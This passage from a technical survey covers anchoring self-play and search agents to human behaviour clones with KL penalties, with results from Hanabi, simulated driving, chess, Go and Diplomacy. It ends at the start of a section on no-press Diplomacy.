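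Hu and colleagues' 2022 paper on Hanabi used about 240,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena, without filtering out weak players. Their clone's *prediction accuracy*, or how often a policy's most likely action matches the one a person took, was 63.6% on games not used to train it. Jacob and colleagues used three existing chess clones called Maia, each fitted to about 10 million online games between players of similar rating, and fitted a Go clone to about 73,000 professional games. The chess clones predicted 51% to 53% of moves and the Go clone 58%. Even a perfect clone would score below 100%, because people in the same position choose differently. If 60% choose one move and 40% another, no policy can predict more than 60% of their choices.

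### What a clone gets wrong

Maximum-likelihood training gives a blunder the same weight as any other recorded action. If players overlook a certain threat one time in ten, a faithful clone makes the same mistake equally often. A clone also averages over players with different conventions. If half the players in a Hanabi archive use a colour hint to mean "play" and half use it to mean "save", the clone plays the hinted card half the time, which suits neither group. A network that receives the game's full history as input can adjust to the kind of player it is imitating, but only after some moves that reveal what kind that is.

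Skill averages out in the same way. Hu and colleagues observe that a clone of players of mixed ability usually plays at a middling level, so an agent that practises with it learns little about strong partners. To address this, they generated practice partners at several skill levels.

Clones of strong players tend to play worse than the people they imitate. According to Jacob and colleagues, the Maia network fitted to players rated 1900 to 1999 appears to be weaker than those players, except in bullet games, which give players very little time to think. Go clones have not got past a middling expert level on online servers, although they were trained on top players' games. This is probably because strong players look several moves ahead, while a clone picks a move without search. The bullet exception fits this explanation, because people in a hurry rely on intuition instead of looking ahead.

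A clone of weak players can play better than they do. The weakest Maia networks seem to beat the players they copy when the networks mostly choose their most likely move. If 60% of players find the right move and the other 40% make eight different mistakes between them, a policy that always plays the most common move avoids every mistake. Hu and colleagues tested the Hanabi clone this way, and it averaged 19.72 with a copy of itself, while the people in its training games averaged 15.88. A copy is also an unusually easy partner, because it shares all the clone's habits. But a penalty for leaving the anchor uses the clone's full probabilities, so the mistakes made by the 40% remain in the anchor and the reward has to steer the agent away from them.

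A clone behaves almost arbitrarily in situations absent from the data. In Hanabi, an agent practising with a clone may try signals that no person has ever used, and the data doesn't determine how the clone responds. In driving, a clone gets into unfamiliar situations by itself. A small steering error takes the car slightly off any path a person drove, the next error is then likely to be larger, and the errors accumulate.

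Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a clone on nine-second traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The trained clone matched 97% to 99% of the recorded actions. But when it controlled every car in the scenes it had learned from, only 50% of the cars reached their destinations, 13% left the road and 14% collided.

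The records account for part of this. The researchers had to infer steering and acceleration from recorded positions and round them to one of 651 actions. When they replayed the rounded actions of randomly chosen drivers, only 68% reached the destination. The clone was also confident about vehicles it had not learned from, despite having little basis for it. The entropy of its choices for those vehicles averaged about 0.26, compared with 6.48 for an even spread over all 651 actions.

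### Shuffling the colours

The designer of a clone also decides which human habits it can learn. Each time Hu and colleagues drew a recorded Hanabi game for training, they randomly shuffled the five colours in both the player's observations and actions. Five colours have 120 possible orders, so one game can serve as 120 different examples, and the network does not have to learn the same lesson separately for red and for blue.

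The shuffling also removes any preference people have among colours. Suppose five colour hints would work equally well, and people choose red 40% of the time and each of the others 15%. After shuffling, each colour appears 20% of the time. An anchor fitted to this data gives the agent no reason to choose red, even though a human partner would find red the least surprising. Shuffling preserves habits that concern ranks, the positions of cards in the hand, or the difference between colour hints and rank hints, so the clone can still learn that a colour hint means "play" and a rank hint means "save".

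Other-play uses the same relabellings, so the shuffled clone loses exactly the conventions that other-play removes and keeps those that other-play leaves to chance. If the players in the archive have no shared colour preference, the clone loses nothing from the shuffling.

In traffic, the same trick could be ruinous. The mirror image of a road scene is also a plausible road scene, so a designer short of data might double the archive by flipping every recording. On an empty road, a clone trained on that archive would choose each side half the time. Relabellings that leave a game unchanged are tempting because they multiply the data without further collection. But the options they swap earn the same reward, so a designer who uses one discards the human preference that would break the tie.

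### Half an hour of driving

Driving is a good setting for studying how much human data an anchor needs, because researchers can easily simulate practice and choose how much human data to use from a large archive. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used only 30 minutes of data, made up of 200 nine-second scenes. From each scene they took only the trajectory of the recording car, since its sensors tracked other vehicles less accurately.

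They then trained agents by self-play in the same 200 scenes, with one policy controlling every car. A car earned 1 for reaching its destination and nothing otherwise, and the simulator removed cars that collided or left the road. The learning algorithm was *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Their version, human-regularised PPO or HR-PPO, minimises

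$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda\, D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

with λ = 0.06, where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is the loss that PPO normally minimises.

To approximate human partners, Cornelisse and Vinitsky had the policy control one randomly chosen car while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The table shows the results on 10,000 scenes not used in training.

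| Policy | Reaches destination | Leaves the road | Collides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play without an anchor | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with the anchor | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The anchor roughly halved collisions with recorded drivers, partly because the anchored agents fit better with people. When copies of themselves drove the other cars, the unanchored agents collided in 8.9% of cases and the anchored agents in 6.4%. Replacing the copies with recorded drivers tripled the unanchored agents' collision rate and slightly more than doubled the anchored agents' rate. The difference was larger for cars whose paths crossed those of others. More than 70% of the recorded paths crossed no other, which makes the average difference smaller.

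The anchored agents collided about as often as the clone but completed far more trips. The clone also had fewer chances to collide because it left the road so often. Learning from the reward corrected many of the clone's faults, and the clone was still useful as a guide.

Across ten training runs per method on a smaller set of 50 scenes, the anchored agents reached their destinations less often than the unanchored ones (91.1% versus 93.6%) and collided more often (5.0% versus 3.3%). These low collision rates suggest that the agents' partners were copies of themselves, and an agent gains nothing from human habits when its partners are copies.

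### A larger model as the anchor

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the half-hour clone with a traffic model fitted to the Waymo archive. The basic model, SMART, predicts each road user's next short movement from the scene so far, much as a language model predicts the next word. The main anchor was CAT-K, a version of SMART trained further on its own simulated driving. The anchor takes in the whole scene, while each agent has only its surroundings within 50 metres, so the anchor can pass on some of what a better-informed driver would do. It is needed only during training, and the resulting agents are about 50 times smaller and run about ten times faster.

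SPACeR penalises $D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$, the opposite direction from HR-PPO, and adds a bonus of $\alpha \ln \tau(a)$ for each action the agent takes. The two terms are closely related, because

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = -H(\pi) - \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \tau(a)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the agent's policy. The bonus is the second part of the divergence without the first. On its own, it therefore rewards an agent for always taking the single best-scoring action, when people vary.

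Chang and colleagues measured human-likeness with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. This benchmark simulates each scene 32 times and scores how probable the recorded person's speed, spacing and position on the road are among the simulated outcomes. It combines nine such measures into a realism score between 0 and 1. In an ablation, agents with only the task reward scored 0.70. Adding the divergence penalty raised the score to 0.73, while adding the bonus instead left it nearly unchanged at 0.69.

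In the main comparison, realism was 0.710 for self-play without an anchor, 0.716 for HR-PPO, 0.741 for SPACeR and 0.766 for CAT-K itself. The HR-PPO clone in this comparison also learned from the Waymo training set, so the amount of driving data does not explain why the larger model made a better anchor. SPACeR also scored higher than HR-PPO for simulated pedestrians and cyclists, at 0.729 against 0.668.

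The quality of the large model mattered little. When Chang and colleagues used a SMART model a tenth the size, with a realism of only 0.636, the agents trained with it still scored 0.732. They conclude that the anchor is a loose guide that agents improve on through practice.

This evidence concerns realism, which is not the same as human compatibility. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a parking lot while the agent drove straight on along the road. The agent received a low benchmark score although it had done nothing wrong. The benchmark can also reward an agent for reproducing collisions that exist only because of sensor noise in the recordings.

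### From ten minutes to thirty hours

Cornelisse and Vinitsky fixed the amount of human driving, and Chang and colleagues varied the size of the anchor. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, varied the data itself. Their method has two stages. They first fit a clone to the recording car's trajectory in 67, 200, 1,200 or 12,000 scenes, which amount to about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of driving. They then freeze the clone and train a new agent from scratch by self-play, minimising

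$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[ D(\tau(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)) \big]$$

with λ = 0.075. The expectation runs over the situations the agent itself reaches. Unlike the data term in augmented self-play, the anchor therefore guides the agent everywhere, including in places where the clone has little to go on.

The reward is deliberately sparse, with 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The policy controls every road user in training, so human behaviour influences training only through the anchor and the layout of the scenes. SPACeR's main experiments had replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists during training, which makes the anchor's contribution harder to isolate. Each agent trained for 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second, or about 63 years of simulated driving, in 15 hours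 on one consumer graphics card.

For the main test, the policy drove the car that had recorded each of 10,000 unseen scenes, while all other road users replayed their recorded movements. A collision counts as the car's fault if the other road user was in front of it and the car was moving towards them. The imitation baseline is SMART, whose 52-day version is a published model with CAT-K training, fitted to all 500,000 scenes in the archive.

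| Policy | Human driving imitated | Trips without mishap | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
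| SMART | 30 minutes | 37.9% | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 30 hours | 60.1% | 6.8% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| SMART | 52 days | 65.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions to a third. Sixty times as much data brought no clear further reduction, since the differences between 0.6%, 0.7% and 0.8% are within the margins of error. Pure imitation kept improving with more data, but it needed all 52 days to get below the unanchored agents' collision rate of 2.1%. As in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, the agent seems to learn to drive from practice and to need human data only for its driving style.

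However, the anchored agents left the road about twice as often as the unanchored ones. When the anchor was trained on 30 minutes of data, this cancelled the gain from fewer collisions, so the share of trips without mishap hardly changed. With 10 minutes of data, that share fell. The 10-minute agents had fewer at-fault collisions than the unanchored ones but more collisions overall. Many of the extra collisions were probably rear-end ones, because a replayed driver does not brake for an agent that is slower than the car in the recording.

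Collisions were also milder with an anchor. The most severe one changed the car's speed by 14.8 metres per second without an anchor and 7.4 with one. The share of collisions above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises steeply, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The published averages, 2.10 metres per second without an anchor and 1.78 with one, are harder to trust. The same table reports that 23.3% of the unanchored agents' collisions exceeded 15 miles per hour and another 38.3% exceeded 5, which would make their average at least 2.4 metres per second.

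Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. SMART, trained on 52 days of data, scored 0.755, although it completed far fewer trips without mishap. More human data therefore makes pure imitation more realistic, but the gain from this small clone seems to level off within the first 30 minutes of data.

### Slower trips and missing rewards

The largest change was in speed. Unanchored agents took 38 steps on average to finish their trips, and anchored agents took 64. The agents' average distance from the recorded driver's position, measured along the road, was 13.3 metres without the anchor and 5.6 metres with it. Cornelisse and colleagues describe the anchored agents as more considerate, leaving larger gaps, cutting in less and giving way at junctions.

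The longer trip is a large part of what makes the driving humanlike, though a passenger might see it as a drawback. The destination is the recorded driver's last position, so a person typically needs most of the nine-second scene, or about 90 steps, to get there, and even the anchored agents arrive sooner.

The training objective discounts reward by 1% per step, so arriving 26 steps later lowers the value of the destination by about 23%. To slow the agent down, the anchor therefore has to outweigh the incentive to arrive sooner, not just break a tie between equally good ways of driving. The reward also omits comfort, speed limits and the nerves of other drivers, and the anchor fills in for these omissions. Most work on human-regularised games starts from a complete reward, such as the score in Hanabi, while a driving reward leaves out much of what people care about. Cornelisse and Vinitsky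 raised this concern in 2024 and consider it an open question whether a KL penalty can make up for the missing parts.

Some of the improvement in the 30-minute result comes from learning conventions in the strict sense, such as who goes first at a junction, and some comes from learning to drive less aggressively in general. A designer could also have taught the agent to drive less aggressively by adding a term to the reward.

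### How far the driving result reaches

Replayed drivers are a weak substitute for human partners because they never react to the agent. They cannot brake to avoid it or be confused by it. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore ran a second test with simulated drivers that follow a simple rule, staying in the middle of their lane and keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. They used 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed those of many others. The table shows at-fault collisions for agents that had practised in 50,000 scenes.

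| Human driving in the anchor | With replayed people | With rule-based drivers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| SMART, 52 days | 2.7% | not available |

Collision rates rose for every policy in these harder scenes. The researchers write that the anchored agents keep the same lead over the imitation baseline here, but their figures show that the 52-day model matched them on at-fault collisions. That model still completed far fewer trips without mishap. When the other drivers react, the anchor's benefit is small, and with three hours of data it almost disappears. The share of trips without mishap also barely changed, at 89.3% without an anchor, 89.0% with 30 minutes of data and 90.8% with 30 hours. The size of the benefit therefore depends on which simulated drivers stand in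 for people. Because the drivers here follow rules and are not people, these results don't show that the anchor would fail on real roads.

An agent can also do well on the replay test by adapting to recorded traffic that never reacts to it, but this is of limited use when other drivers respond. Agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against recorded traffic had at-fault collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of replayed scenes, fewer than any anchored self-play agent. When they drove with copies of themselves, their rate was 0.8% to 1.2%.

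The 30 minutes count only the driving that the anchor imitates. The agents also practised in up to 50,000 scenes, about five days' worth, taken from recordings of human traffic. Each scene supplies the road layout and every road user's starting position and actual destination. This information is easier to collect than good driving data, but it matters more than the anchor does. In the 200 hard scenes, agents with a 30-minute anchor had at-fault collisions 34.6% of the time after practising in only ten scenes and 2.6% after practising in 50,000. For unanchored agents, the rate fell from 46.2% to 4.9%.

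Simulated practice also explains much of the progress since 2024. Cornelisse and Vinitsky were limited to 140 million steps in 200 scenes, and their unanchored agents collided with replayed traffic 27.3% of the time. In a 2026 study, the rate for unanchored agents was 2.7%. The two rates are only roughly comparable because the studies used different simulators and controlled different cars.

Starting positions and destinations may be enough to settle some conventions. A car that starts in the left lane, facing forwards, with a destination further along it, has little reason to cross to the other side. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of this. The researchers fitted a clone to 3,200 scenes from Boston, where people drive on the right, and used it as both the starting policy and the anchor for self-play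 on maps of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The maps included the direction of traffic, and the researchers also supplied information such as speed limits and traffic density, but the agents had no recorded driving from Singapore to imitate.

The Boston clone completed 42% of trips in Singapore and sometimes drifted into oncoming traffic. After self-play, the agents completed between 87% and 94%, depending on when training stopped, and in the published examples they kept left. Realism rose from 0.680 to between 0.757 and 0.770. The map and the reward therefore corrected an anchor trained on the wrong side of the road for Singapore. Driving on the wrong side explained little of the clone's low completion rate, since it still completed only 44% of trips when Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore maps so that traffic kept right.

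The anchor again mostly affected driving style. Agents trained in Singapore without it completed 99% of trips, but their realism was only about 0.65 to 0.70. A stronger penalty made the driving more realistic but reduced the number of completed trips. Adding human driving data from Singapore to the training brought a further modest gain. The researchers acknowledge that a map cannot convey local driving culture.

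Wang and colleagues also tested cross-play among five training runs, which the other driving studies did not report. Agents did as well with partners from other runs as with their own copies, completing 94.3% of trips in both cases at one stage of training. The researchers credit the shared anchor, but they report cross-play only for anchored agents, so the maps and destinations could also be responsible. The test was also undemanding, because half of the evaluation scenes contained three vehicles or fewer.

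Nobody yet knows how good an anchor has to be. On their own, the four clones in the data-scaling study completed between 24% and 67% of replayed trips without mishap, but the agents trained with them performed similarly once the clones had at least 30 minutes of data. Together with SPACeR's results for small models, this suggests that a mediocre clone is often enough. However, the four clones differed only in how much data they learned from. Cornelisse and colleagues say the effects of other properties, such as how widely a clone spreads its probability, are unresolved.

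The data for these clones also came from experienced people driving Waymo's own cars by hand, whose habits are probably much more consistent than those of ordinary motorists. Half an hour of data may be enough to capture the style of such a group. An archive that mixes incompatible conventions is harder to learn from, because more records of the same mixture would only give a more precise estimate of the average.

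## Adding the human prior to search at decision time

A cloned policy picks a move without checking what happens next. With search at decision time, the agent explores possible continuations before each move and estimates where they lead, which exposes blunders that the clone would repeat. The search leaves the networks trained on human games unchanged.

Strong play alone does not make an agent human-like. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play. These versions predicted only about 35% to 43% of human moves, while the clone predicted 58%. The search therefore needs a penalty for departing from the clone's policy. The designer can change the penalty's weight between games without retraining.

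### How tree search stays near the clone

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), the method AlphaZero uses, builds a tree of possible continuations through many simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and works its way down the tree. At every position on the way, it takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $n(a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that tried move *a* from this position, and $N$ is the total for all moves. $Q(a)$ is the average result of those simulations, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, a value network estimates the result from there, and the search updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the agent picks each move with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that tried it.

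The second term is a bonus, scaled by the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$, that is larger for moves that are more probable under the anchor τ. The bonus for a move shrinks each time a simulation tries it. With $c_{\text{puct}} = 2$, a move that people play 1% of the time has a bonus of only 0.14 after 49 simulations, so a short search may never try it. The search applies the same rule to the opponent's moves, so it mostly considers replies that a person might make.

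Nobody designed this rule as a KL penalty, but it works like one. Grill and colleagues show why in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. Let $|A|$ be the number of legal moves, and let $\hat\pi(a) = (1+n(a))/(|A|+N)$ be the share of simulations that move *a* has received, counting one extra for every move. The rule then becomes

$$Q(a) + \lambda_N \frac{\tau(a)}{\hat\pi(a)}, \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c_{\text{puct}}\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

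Each simulation goes to the move with the highest sum, which raises that move's share and so lowers its sum. Over time, this pushes the sums towards equality. Equal sums are also the condition for the best policy under a penalty on $D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$, so the shares approach the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\, D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

Jacob and colleagues print this objective with a plus sign, which would reward the agent for diverging from the anchor, and in their main text λ grows with $\sqrt{N}$. Both are mistakes, since the abstract of the published version describes algorithms that penalise divergence, and an appendix gives a formula for λ that shrinks as $N$ grows.

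For large $N$, λ is roughly $c_{\text{puct}}/\sqrt{N}$, so running a hundred times as many simulations makes the penalty one-tenth as strong. An engine that runs more simulations therefore moves away from human style unless its designer raises $c_{\text{puct}}$ in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$.

Suppose the clone gives a 60% probability to a natural-looking capture that loses a piece, with a value of −0.4, and 40% to a safe move with a value of 0.1. Jacob and colleagues ran 49 simulations beyond the first and took λ to be $c_{\text{puct}}\sqrt{N}/N$, which is $c_{\text{puct}}/7$ when $N = 49$. Under the exact solution, the agent plays the capture 51% of the time when $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 10, 26% when it is 2 and 8% when it is 0.5.

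Short searches follow this solution only loosely. If the values did not change during the search, each move's share would end up within $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$ of the exact solution. With 30 legal moves and 49 simulations, that allows an error of up to 37 percentage points. Grill and colleagues suggest computing the policy directly from the estimated values instead of counting simulations, which helped most when there were few simulations.

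### Chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues applied this search to the three Maia chess clones and to their own Go clone. The table shows how often each agent's most likely move matched the human player's. The win rates are for the search against the clone it was built on, over 1,000 games per setting, with a draw counting as half a win. The chess win rates are for the clone of players rated 1900 to 1999.

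| $c_{\text{puct}}$ | Chess, 1100 | Chess, 1500 | Chess, 1900 | Chess win rate | Go professionals | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | | 57.8% | |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
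| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

For the 1900-rated players and the Go professionals, lowering $c_{\text{puct}}$ from 10 to 2 made the agent both stronger and more human-like. Below 2, it kept getting stronger but predicted human moves less accurately. Maia's creators had earlier found that adding tree search made predictions worse, but they used a standard engine's settings. The difference in anchor strength explains why the results differ.

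The gains in accuracy are small. The largest is 1.1 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in 90 moves. The standard errors are about 0.1 points, so the improvement is real for the stronger players but barely distinguishable from noise for those rated 1100. A few moves can decide a game, which is probably why such small changes in accuracy go with high win rates.

Part of the added strength could come from the agent choosing less randomly rather than from looking ahead. Jacob and colleagues checked this by lowering the *temperature* of both agents to 0.3, which shifts probability towards each agent's more likely moves. At $c_{\text{puct}} = 10$, the chess win rate fell from 72.2% to 62.4%, so less random play explains a good part of the advantage there. At $c_{\text{puct}} = 2$, it fell only from 88.0% to 86.1%.

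Other results support the idea that the search captures some of the planning people do. The best setting raised accuracy for 1900-rated players by 0.8 points in three-minute chess games and by 2.2 points (standard error about 0.6) in games with 15 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move. Search also helped each chess clone more when the clone predicted players stronger than those it had learned from.

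Search also improved the predicted probabilities of human moves. Jacob and colleagues measured *cross-entropy*, the average of $-\ln \pi(a)$ over the moves people played, which is lower when the policy gave those moves more probability. They computed the policy from the exact solution because a move that people played but search never simulated would otherwise have zero probability, making the cross-entropy infinite. Cross-entropy fell from 1.440 to 1.418 for the 1900-rated players and from 1.388 to 1.359 for the Go professionals.

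### Matching the strength of human opponents

These win rates come from games between programs, so they don't show whether the agent is as strong as the people it imitates. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on the chess website Lichess. Their agent, Allie, learned from 91 million fast games. Its network takes the moves so far and both players' ratings, and predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win.

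The adaptive version of the search runs a number of simulations proportional to the predicted thinking time, averaging 50. Allie therefore looks further ahead where a person would think longer. Zhang and colleagues also raise $c_{\text{puct}}$ with the square root of the number of simulations, which keeps the influence of the human policy constant. Their formula has the same minus sign and the same dependence of λ on $N$ as the formula of Grill and colleagues, but its KL divergence is in the opposite direction.

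The table compares each agent's performance with its opponents' ratings, grouped into 200-point bands. In this system, a player rated 193 points higher than an opponent scores about 75%.

| Agent | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
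| Allie, always the most likely move | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie with fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400, even though its network took their ratings into account. A version that always chose the most likely move for a 2500-rated player still lost 75% of its games against these players. Adaptive search closed the gap in strength. It also did much better than fixed search with the same average number of simulations, so where the agent looked ahead mattered as well as how much.

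Against the weakest players, adaptive search made Allie's strength match its opponents' slightly less well, raising its performance rating from 1134 to 1196. Beginners overlook tactics that even a short search finds, so search makes an agent play less like them. This fits Jacob and colleagues' finding that search hardly improved predictions for players rated 1100.

Search hardly changed average prediction accuracy, which was 55.7% without it and 55.9% with either kind. The adaptive version predicted moves better than the clone only for players rated 2300 and above. An agent can therefore match people's moves equally often on average and still be hundreds of rating points weaker than the best of them, because a fatal blunder lowers accuracy no more than a harmless difference in taste does.

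In a survey after the games, 28.9% of Allie's opponents strongly agreed that it played like a human, compared with 24.8% of Maia's. For enjoyment, the figures were 38.6% and 27.5%. The players knew they were facing a program, which may have affected their answers. Several complained about late-game blunders and long pauses before moves that had no reasonable alternative.

### A human style for a stronger engine

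In July 2024, KataGo's developers added a network that predicts human moves. It can imitate players of different ranks and professionals from different historical periods. According to a post in the announcement thread, *KataGo v1.15.x*, the Go programs Crazystone and Zen had human-imitating networks from about 2013 that reached low to middle dan level (strong amateur) without search. But KataGo's users can combine the human network with a superhuman engine.

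The release notes, KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, compare the human network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading". In Go, reading means working out sequences of moves ahead. The network alone therefore falls short of the best players. To make up for this, the developers recommend in the program's documentation, *Analysis Engine*, that users choose each move with a probability proportional to

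$$\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/0.5}$$

This is the exact solution for a penalty on $D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$ with λ = 0.5. The setting's name, `humanSLChosenMovePiklLambda`, refers to piKL, Jacob and colleagues' method of regularising a policy with a KL penalty.

A difference of 0.5 in $Q$ corresponds to about 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. If people play one move ten times as often as another, it stays the more likely choice until its $Q$ is lower by 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ 1.15, or about 58 percentage points. The suggested value thus removes disastrous moves but leaves many ordinary human mistakes. Users who want stronger play can lower the value.

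Here, KataGo's self-play network evaluates the moves, and the human network influences which one the program finally picks. The search must still examine the moves people are likely to play, because otherwise it would have no good estimate of their value. The developers therefore suggest devoting about half of the simulations to these moves, in a way that does not bias the engine's evaluations.

The evaluations assume superhuman play afterwards, so a move may look good only because KataGo could find the difficult follow-up. Another group of settings addresses this by using the human network for about 90% of the choices inside the search tree, while KataGo still evaluates the positions at the end of each line. The documentation describes these settings as largely untried.

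A later KataGo release, *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes*, includes an example configuration for very strong play, possibly slightly superhuman, with some human style. The developers give no measurements of how human-like it is.

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024) measured the human network by its accuracy, the probability it gave to people's moves, and the distance between successive moves. They found that a compromise between sampling from the network's probabilities and always playing its most likely move was better for reaching a desired strength. Adjusting the probabilities for the distance from the previous move also made the play more human-like, so some of the gap between a clone and people comes from the prior itself.

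### Searching when everyone moves at once

Chess and Go players take turns and can see the whole position, but in Diplomacy all seven players issue orders at the same time. The value of an attack depends on whether its target is defending that turn, and a predictable attacker is easy to stop. Ordinary tree search is unsound here because it can't handle choices that players make simultaneously and may need to randomise.

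For such games, Jacob and colleagues developed *piKL-hedge*. It adds an anchor to Hedge, an algorithm that repeatedly raises the probability of actions that would have done well so far. In their Diplomacy agent, it looks one turn ahead:

1. The clone proposes up to 30 of the most likely sets of orders for each player.
2. In each of 512 rounds, every simulated player draws one set of orders from its current policy.
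3. For each player and each candidate, the search estimates what that candidate would have earned against the orders the others drew. A value network based on human games predicts the final score from the resulting position.
4. Each player's policy shifts towards candidates that have earned more on average, while the anchor pulls it back towards what people do.

After the last round, the search averages each player's policy over all the rounds. The agent draws its real orders from its own average.

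Let $\bar u_t(a)$ be the average that candidate *a* would have earned over the first *t* rounds. With a learning rate η, the policy for the next round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\bar u_t(a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a)}{\lambda + 1/(\eta t)}\right)$$

This rearranges the formula in the paper's proofs. The published pseudocode counts rounds slightly differently, which makes no difference in the long run.

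The term $1/(\eta t)$ makes the policy less sensitive to the averages in early rounds, when they rest on little evidence. As *t* grows, the term shrinks toward zero and the formula approaches $\tau(a)\,e^{\bar u_t(a)/\lambda}$, the exact solution for a single decision with $\bar u_t$ in place of $Q$. If λ is zero, the anchor drops out and the formula becomes ordinary Hedge.

Because every simulated player is penalized for departing from the anchor, the search keeps the agent's own orders close to human play and predicts human-like orders from everyone else. These predictions matter in Diplomacy, where support orders have to match other players' orders.

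### What the theorems guarantee

Jacob and colleagues prove two results about the averaged policy $\bar\pi$. The first limits how far it can stray from the anchor:

$$D(\bar\pi \,\|\, \tau) \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{R_T}{T} + D_{\max}\right)$$

Here $D_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the reward, and $T$ is the number of rounds. The *regret* $R_T$ is how much more the player would have earned in total, after penalties, with the best fixed policy. With a suitable learning rate, whatever the opponents do, regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so $R_T/T$ goes to zero.

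The proof uses the fact that copying the anchor is one of the available fixed policies and incurs no penalty. If a player's average penalty exceeded the most it could gain in reward, the player would have done better to copy the anchor, so its regret would be positive. By convexity, the averaged policy is no further from the anchor than the individual policies are on average.

This result holds for any number of players and any mix of motives, but the limit it sets is weak. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so with λ = 0.1 the long-run divergence can be as large as 10. A policy that always chose an action people choose 1% of the time would have a divergence of only 4.6. With λ = 0.001, the limit is 1,000, which rules out almost nothing.

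The second theorem applies only to two-player zero-sum games. If both players use piKL-hedge, their averaged policies approach an approximate equilibrium of the original game, in which neither player can gain more than $\lambda\beta$ by changing its policy. Here β is $\ln(1/\tau(a))$ for the action with the lowest probability under the anchor, and the limit is the larger of the two players' values of λβ. If that probability is 1%, the limit is 0.46 with λ = 0.1 and about 0.005 with λ = 0.001. Lowering λ therefore strengthens this guarantee but weakens the first one.

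The restriction to zero-sum games matters because averaging can destroy coordination. Suppose two simulated drivers both keep left in half of the rounds and both keep right in the other half. They never crash, but each driver's averaged policy chooses left or right with equal probability. Two drivers who follow these averages independently would choose different sides half the time.

The theorems also don't establish which convention the search will reach. In the earlier matching game, both conventions are stable when the anchor puts 60% on A and λ = 0.1. The players start with even chances, so both draw B in the first round one time in four. With a learning rate of 0.4, each then chooses B with a probability of 59% in the second round, although the anchor gives it only 40%. If they keep drawing B together, both players can settle on B.

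Even in a zero-sum game, the theorems would not strictly cover the search that Jacob and colleagues ran, because the proofs assume a small, constant learning rate and the Diplomacy agent used one that shrank from round to round according to a rule of thumb. The evidence for piKL-hedge in games with mixed motives is therefore experimental.

### No-press Diplomacy

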